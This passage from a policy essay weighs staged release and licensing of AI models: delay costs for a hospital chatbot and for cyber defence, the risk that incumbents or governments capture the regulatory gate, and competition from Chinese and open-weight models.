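If the chatbot in the emergency departments lowered the rate of death and admission from 5% to 4.5%, 3,000 of the 600,000 patients who waited would have died or needed admission because of the delay. If it raised the rate by as much, the delay would have spared 3,000. Recent models do well enough on real cases that a benefit seems more likely than harm. That is a good reason to keep the stages short and to include every hospital in the draw instead of making most of them wait for the results.

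Delay is a weaker argument against any staging at all. A health service can rarely train the staff of 40 departments in the same week, so some departments would have waited anyway, and drawing lots for the order does patients little harm.

Delay can be more harmful in computer security, where defenders find and fix flaws with the same models that attackers use to exploit them. If attackers already have a model good enough to exploit flaws, withholding a better one from defenders makes everyone less safe. The executive order partly allows for this by letting the government and the developer choose trusted partners to receive early access.

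### Who would control the gate

Opponents of licensing fear that incumbents will write the rules. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would adopt the main requirements of several state laws and then prevent states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A single national rule would spare developers from complying with many different ones, but a company that wanted to weaken it would have to persuade only one government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, would let federal law override state law only on narrow matters, and only if the federal law met minimum standards. The group also wants the government to approve any private evaluators and keep the power to act if they fail.

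The cost of compliance is a smaller problem for frontier models than for most products. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training one at over $100 million in 2024, so a small firm that couldn't afford safety tests probably couldn't have built the model. But a rule that spread to cheaper models could protect the incumbents, much as purchasing controls could have protected the first hospitals to buy a robot. A threshold based on computing alone is a poor way to decide which models a rule should cover. Tech Policy Press points out that developers can make a model more capable after the main training with little extra computing, and argues that regulators should also consider how widely people use it.

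The government could abuse a gate as well. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. The Center for American Progress disagrees with it about regulation but similarly fears that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy of the American framework would make it hard to detect. Published criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal to a court would reduce the danger, and Anthropic has asked for a legal process along these lines.

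### Rivals abroad

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The Fable case gives this some support, because Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws and produce the same exploit. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the American framework excludes models that developers publish for anyone to download. The framework is also voluntary, so it was never likely to bind Chinese companies. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that even developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

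How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. If that lead is several months, a 30-day review would use up only part of it, but a two-year trial before every release would more than erase it. An agreement with China could allow longer delays, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

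The argument about foreign rivals is strongest for developing models with military or hacking abilities. It is a weak argument against setting conditions on how a country uses AI at home. If a hospital in Shanghai gives its doctors an untested chatbot a year before a hospital in Chicago does, patients in Chicago are no worse off, and their doctors may be able to learn from the results.
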